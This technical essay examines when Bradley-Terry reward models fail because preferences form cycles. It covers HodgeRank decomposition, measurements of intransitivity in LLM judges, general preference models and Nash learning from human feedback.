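The reply holds whenever strong stochastic transitivity does. Under this condition, if A beats B at least half the time, A does at least as well as B against every other opponent. A's weighted Borda count is then at least as high as B's, however often each opponent occurs, so the sampling can't reverse their order. This covers any judge whose accuracy depends only on the score gap. Sun and colleagues simulated such a judge, so their evidence doesn't show whether order consistency holds when pairs with the same score gap differ in difficulty.

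The similarity effect removes this protection. In a slightly changed version of the opening example, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 54% of the time, so the true order is A, B, C. With equally common pairs and free scores, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks C above B by about 0.55, because B's losses to A, its corrected version, outweigh its narrow lead over C. Hidden context can have the same effect, as it did when the fit ranked B above a response that a majority preferred.

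A small test can show whether a pipeline has this problem. The judge compares each pair among a response, its corrected version, and an unrelated response. Under Bradley-Terry, the correction should raise the log-odds of beating the unrelated response by the log-odds that the corrected version beats the original. In the opening example, the rise is 0.08 instead of 2.94. With 100 independent labels on each of the three pairs, the standard error of the discrepancy is about 0.5, so 300 labels are enough to detect a failure this large.

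## When preferences form cycles

Similar responses and mixed judges can produce preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula but still give the responses a clear order. Other preferences give them no order at all. Suppose three explanations of the tides differ in accuracy, clarity and brevity, and a judge comparing any two prefers the one that does better on at least two of these criteria.

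| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose response A beats response B on accuracy and brevity, B beats response C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Preferring the winner of each pair is reasonable, but if A scores above B and B scores above C, then A also scores above C, so no set of scores reproduces all three preferences.

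### Where a cycle comes from

The table could also describe three judges who each care about one criterion. Every judge then has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only in the pooled labels. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) points out that a single person who ranks by several criteria can also produce a cycle.

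Pooling judges who each have a consistent ranking can produce only fairly weak cycles. Each judge agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the three win rates in the pool add up to at most 2, an average of 67%. This also holds if a judge's ranking varies from one occasion to the next, as in the random-utility reading of Bradley-Terry. If each response beats the next 80% of the time, the rates add up to 2.4, which disagreement among consistent judges can't explain. Either some judges have cyclic preferences themselves, or the order of presentation caused the cycle.

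A judge who always picks the first response will produce a cycle if the pipeline shows A before B, B before C and C before A. Showing every pair in both orders exposes this bias, because each response in a pair then wins once.

Noise produces apparent cycles too. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one label, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time. Taking the majority of 101 labels per pair doesn't lower that share, because chance still decides each majority. Cycles also appear when Bradley-Terry holds. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, single labels on the three pairs form a cycle in 7.5% of cases. Win rates are more informative than the number of cycles. After 100 labels per pair, the win rate between equally good responses will usually be between 40% and 60%, while the win rates in a strong cycle will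 stay near 80%.

### What the Bradley-Terry fit does with a cycle

Suppose three responses form a real cycle in which each beats the next 80% of the time, and all three pairs are equally common. Each response wins 80% of its comparisons with one opponent and 20% with the other, so all three have the same number of wins. A Bradley-Terry model with a free score for each response therefore gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair.

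The loss is then log 2, or 0.693 nats per comparison. A model that predicted 80% would reach

−(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.500.

The difference of 0.193 is the KL divergence between the preferences and the closest Bradley-Terry model, and more data won't reduce it. A judge who chose by coin toss would produce the same scores and loss, so a developer who looks only at the training loss can't tell strong cyclic preferences from no preferences.

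If the pairs aren't equally common, the fit does rank the responses, and the winner of the most common pair comes first. When A–B pairs are ten times as common as each of the others, A scores 1.13 above B. C scores halfway between them, which puts it above B even though B beats C 80% of the time. When B–C pairs are the common ones instead, B comes first and C last.

### Separating scores from cycles

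A set of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 win probabilities but, as Fang and colleagues note, only n − 1 free scores. With three responses, this leaves one quantity that scores can't represent.

Jiang and colleagues' method, usually called HodgeRank, measures what the scores leave out. It can start from the log-odds for each compared pair. It then finds the scores whose differences are closest to those log-odds in squared error, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. The remainder is the cyclic part. For three responses with equally weighted pairs, as in the following example, each pair's cyclic part is a third of the curl, the paper's term for the sum of the log-odds around the loop.

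| Comparison | Win rate | Log-odds | Part that scores explain | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 2.20 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| B over C | 80% | 1.39 | 0.06 | 1.33 |
| C over A | 60% | 0.41 | −0.92 | 1.33 |

The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the log-odds. The cyclic part makes up 77% of that total here and all of it in the pure 80% cycle.

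Preferences can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 80% of the time. The order is clear, yet 11% of the squared log-odds is cyclic.

With many responses, the location of the inconsistency also matters. Jiang and colleagues separate inconsistency around triangles from inconsistency that appears only around longer loops, which can happen when some pairs have no comparisons. If most of the inconsistency is around triangles, the ranking is probably sound on a coarse scale but unreliable between neighbours. In their example, food lovers may not agree on an order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

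Log-odds are infinite when all of a pair's labels agree, so this version needs repeated labels that vary, or some smoothing. With a single label per pair, one can use +1 for a win and −1 for a loss instead. A triangle is then a cycle exactly when its three values, taken in order around the triangle, add up to 3 or −3. If every pair has a label, the number of cyclic triangles can be calculated from the win totals alone, using a formula that Jiang and colleagues take from Kendall and Smith. For example, if five responses each win two of their four comparisons, five of their ten triangles are cycles.

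### Why generated data can hide cycles

Detecting a cycle requires comparisons that form a loop, and most of the constructions in earlier sections either produce no loops or force every loop to be consistent. Pairs taken from a ranking A, B, C include the label "A beats C", even if the same judge would prefer C when shown only those two. Ratings and reward model scores also put responses in a single order, so pairs built from them are transitive too. Finding no cycles in such a dataset therefore doesn't show whether the judge's own pairwise preferences are transitive.

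Repeated rankings of the same responses can show a cycle in the pooled pairs, but only up to the 67% limit. If the judge's direct comparisons form an 80% cycle, rankings will understate it.

Pipelines that select the best response through two-way comparisons usually make too few of them to reveal a cycle. When Srivastava and colleagues' procedure picks the best of three responses, it compares only two of the three pairs. If the preferences form a cycle in which each response beats the next 80% of the time, whichever response enters last wins 68% of the time, so the label "best" depends mostly on the order of entry.

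Pukdee and colleagues proved that pairs from two independent generators always fit Bradley-Terry, so these pairs can't contain a cycle either, whatever a judge would prefer. Edited pairs usually don't form the closed loops of comparisons needed to test for cycles.

Checking directly for cycles is cheap compared with the rest of a pipeline. Comparing all three pairs in both orders for 1,000 sets of three responses takes 6,000 judgements, which would cost less than $60 at the price Lambert gives for a model's label. If 5% of the sets form cycles, the estimate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate.

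### How often cycles occur

The classic evidence for cycles within one person is Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He offered people choices between gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Some people took the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, where the chances looked almost equal, but took the better chance when choosing between the two extremes. Tversky selected eight participants from 18 because their earlier choices leaned this way, so the experiment shows that such cycles exist but doesn't measure how common they are. A chain of small edits could have the same effect on a judge of text. If each edit shortens an explanation and makes it slightly less precise, the judge may prefer the shorter version at every step and still prefer the original to the last one.

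When judges' preferences are pooled, the chance of a cycle depends on how much the judges agree. If three judges rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a majority cycle, or 5.6%. For a very large panel, the chance is 8.8%. The chance also rises with the number of responses. Sixty-four responses include 21 non-overlapping groups of three, so with three random judges the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 70%.

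Random rankings are a pessimistic assumption. If each of the three judges has a 50% chance of ranking by a shared standard and otherwise ranks at random, the rate of majority cycles among three responses falls from 5.6% to 2.8%. In a very large panel, even a small share of judges following the shared standard eliminates these cycles, because the random rankings cancel out.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measures how often model judges' preferences are not transitive. The researchers used AlpacaEval instructions and existing answers from 20 language models. They chose groups of three models with large or small performance differences, and had two judges compare all three pairs of answers to each instruction. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. The table gives the share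 of instructions on which the three preferences were not transitive.

| Performance of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One far ahead, two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close, one far behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rates are close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. On more than 96% of the instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed when the order of the answers was swapped. These cycles probably occur because the judge can't tell the answers apart. GPT-4-Turbo also produced more cycles on instructions where its preferences depended on the order, but it still produced some where all three preferences stayed the same after the swap. Xu and colleagues suggest that in those cases the judge applies different criteria to different pairs, as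 in the opening example.

Changing the prompt helped little. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, and allowing ties increased both. *ELSPR* (2025) instead proposes removing non-transitive preferences from the data used to train judges. This could remove noise, but if a cycle comes from a real conflict between criteria, deleting it makes the data look more consistent than the preferences are.

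Cycles among the 20 models disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, as long as the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. The paper still reports "soft" violations. GPT-4-Turbo's answers tied with those of GPT-4o, which beat those of Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley-Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the observed rate was 72%. That contradicts Bradley-Terry but not strong stochastic transitivity, which requires only a rate of at least 68%.

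Tests on human votes are similarly ambiguous. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) analysed comparisons from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard. They fitted scores to half of the votes and measured the gap between the predicted win rates and those in the other half. They set the threshold at the gap that only 5% of simulated Bradley-Terry datasets exceed. The gap in the real data exceeded it in about 10% of random splits when they included few chatbots, and in about 60% when they included the 21 that appeared most often.

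This is good evidence that one scale doesn't describe the larger group perfectly, but it doesn't show that anyone's preferences are cyclic. Makur and Singh kept track of which chatbot's answer came first, so a tendency to favour one position would also count as misfit. Thurstone's model fitted the larger group poorly too. A test with more chatbots can also detect smaller departures from the model, which may partly explain the rise from 10% to 60%.

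### Models that replace the score

If scores can't represent a judge's preferences, a model can predict the winner of each pair directly. The simplest design takes the prompt and both responses as input and outputs the log-odds that the first response wins. It can represent any cycle, but comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 runs of the model, while scoring each response separately takes 64. The prediction may also change when the responses swap places.

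Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a vector instead of a score. With two numbers per response, a and b, the log-odds that response i beats response j are

a_i·b_j − b_i·a_j.

Swapping the responses flips the sign, so their order can't affect the prediction. The model runs once per response, and comparing responses then takes only arithmetic. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a_i − a_j, the Bradley-Terry score gap.

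Three arrows of length 1.27, drawn from the same point and 120 degrees apart, can represent the 80% cycle. The formula multiplies two arrows' lengths by the sine of the angle between them, which gives 1.60 × 0.87 = 1.39 for each response against the next, the log-odds of 80%. With longer vectors, the formula adds up several such terms, and with enough entries it can represent any set of win rates. The full model also weights each term according to the prompt.

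The extra freedom requires more data. Under Bradley-Terry, the win rates for A against B and B against C determine the rate for A against C, but with free two-number vectors they don't, so someone has to compare A with C. For ten responses, Bradley-Terry has 9 free quantities, two-number vectors have 17, and unrestricted preferences have 45. (The count is 17, not 20, because some changes to the vectors leave every prediction the same.) As with scores, features that many responses share can reduce the number of comparisons needed. But a dataset without loops provides no evidence about which cycles to predict.

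Zhang and colleagues tested their model on four datasets they built from UltraFeedback to contain cycles, with conflicts between criteria such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It predicted 100% of the preferences correctly on all four, while a Bradley-Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. They describe the Bradley-Terry results as random guessing, which is a little harsh because any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right. A model that assigns each response a score can therefore reach only about 67%. The experiment shows that the vectors can represent cycles when a dataset contains them.

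On RewardBench, the general model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These results use the best of four vector lengths for each base model. RewardBench compares one chosen response with one rejected response for each prompt, so its preferences can't form a cycle. The gains must have another cause. Perhaps the vectors make training easier or let the model use its features more flexibly.

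### Nash learning from human feedback

With a reward model, the best response is simply the one with the highest score. Without scores, a language model needs a different training target. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, defines the target through a game. Two policies, meaning two language models that generate responses, answer the same prompt, and a preference model gives the probability that the first one's response wins. The goal is the policy π whose win rate against its toughest opponent π′ is as high as possible:

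maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

In the 80% cycle, a policy that always gives response A loses 80% of the time to one that always gives C. A policy that gives each of the three responses equally often wins half its comparisons against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee a higher win rate.

The game can favour a response that scores rank last. With win rates of 90% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 60% for C over A, both HodgeRank and a Bradley-Terry fit to equally common pairs rank A first and C last. The solution to the game gives A 37.5% of the time, B 12.5% and C 50%. The solution must leave no opponent with an advantage, so it includes C, which beats A, often enough to counter an opponent who always picks A.

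If one response beats every other more than half the time, Nash learning gives only that response, even if the others form a cycle. It would therefore choose response A in the earlier example, where a majority preferred A to each rival but the Bradley-Terry fit ranked B first.

The method needs reliable predictions for the policies' responses, which change during training. Zhang and colleagues' version, General Preference Optimization (GPO), samples several responses per prompt in each round and scores each response by its average log-odds of being preferred to the others. Using log-odds instead of win probabilities changes the game's solution somewhat, to about 35%, 10% and 55% in the example. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches a solution, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

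They compared general and Bradley-Terry preference models under GPO and an earlier self-play method, SPPO. The table gives win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds, with and without length adjustment.

| Size of preference model and method | Win rate, Bradley-Terry | Win rate, general | Length-adjusted, Bradley-Terry | Length-adjusted, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
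| 2B, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

The general model raised the ordinary win rate and lowered the adjusted one in every row. Over all three rounds, it did better in all 12 ordinary comparisons but in only 2 of the 12 adjusted ones. Its answers were also longer, averaging up to 3,249 tokens compared with 1,969 in the last row. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that modelling cycles improved the answers.

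### Are cycles common enough to matter?

The argument for keeping Bradley-Terry is that cycles are rare and mostly weak. A cycle with win rates of 55% adds only 0.005 nats to the loss per comparison, about a fortieth of what a cycle with win rates of 80% adds. Xu and colleagues count both equally in their percentages. They found that cycles were most common among models of similar quality, where a wrong choice does the least harm.

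AlpacaEval normally ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent, and changing that opponent changed the ranking. To deal with cycles, Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores. The rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, after adjusting for length. A single scale can therefore give a good overall ranking even when some of the comparisons behind it form cycles.

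A reward model has to rank responses to a single prompt, which is harder than ranking by an average over many prompts. At the single-prompt level, GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate was 4% to 8.5%. Cycles were most frequent among responses close in quality, as the top responses in a large sample often are. Both judges in the study are old by now, and newer ones may do better or worse. None of the studies above gives a rate for human judges of text.

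Even so, a rough calculation supports the defenders' view. If 8% of triples were cycles in which each response beat the next 80% of the time, and Bradley-Terry fitted the rest, the extra loss would average about 0.015 nats per comparison. The previous section's example of an explanation, its corrected version and an unrelated response has no cycle, yet its extra loss is about 0.06 nats. Differences in how easy responses are to compare are therefore probably a bigger problem than cycles for pipelines that mix edited and ordinary pairs.

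If the rate of cycles were much higher, such as 20%, the first step would be to check the judge. If its preferences change when the responses swap places, as GPT-3.5-Turbo's usually did, a more flexible preference model would mostly learn the judge's noise. Nearly equal scores are then a fair summary of the labels.
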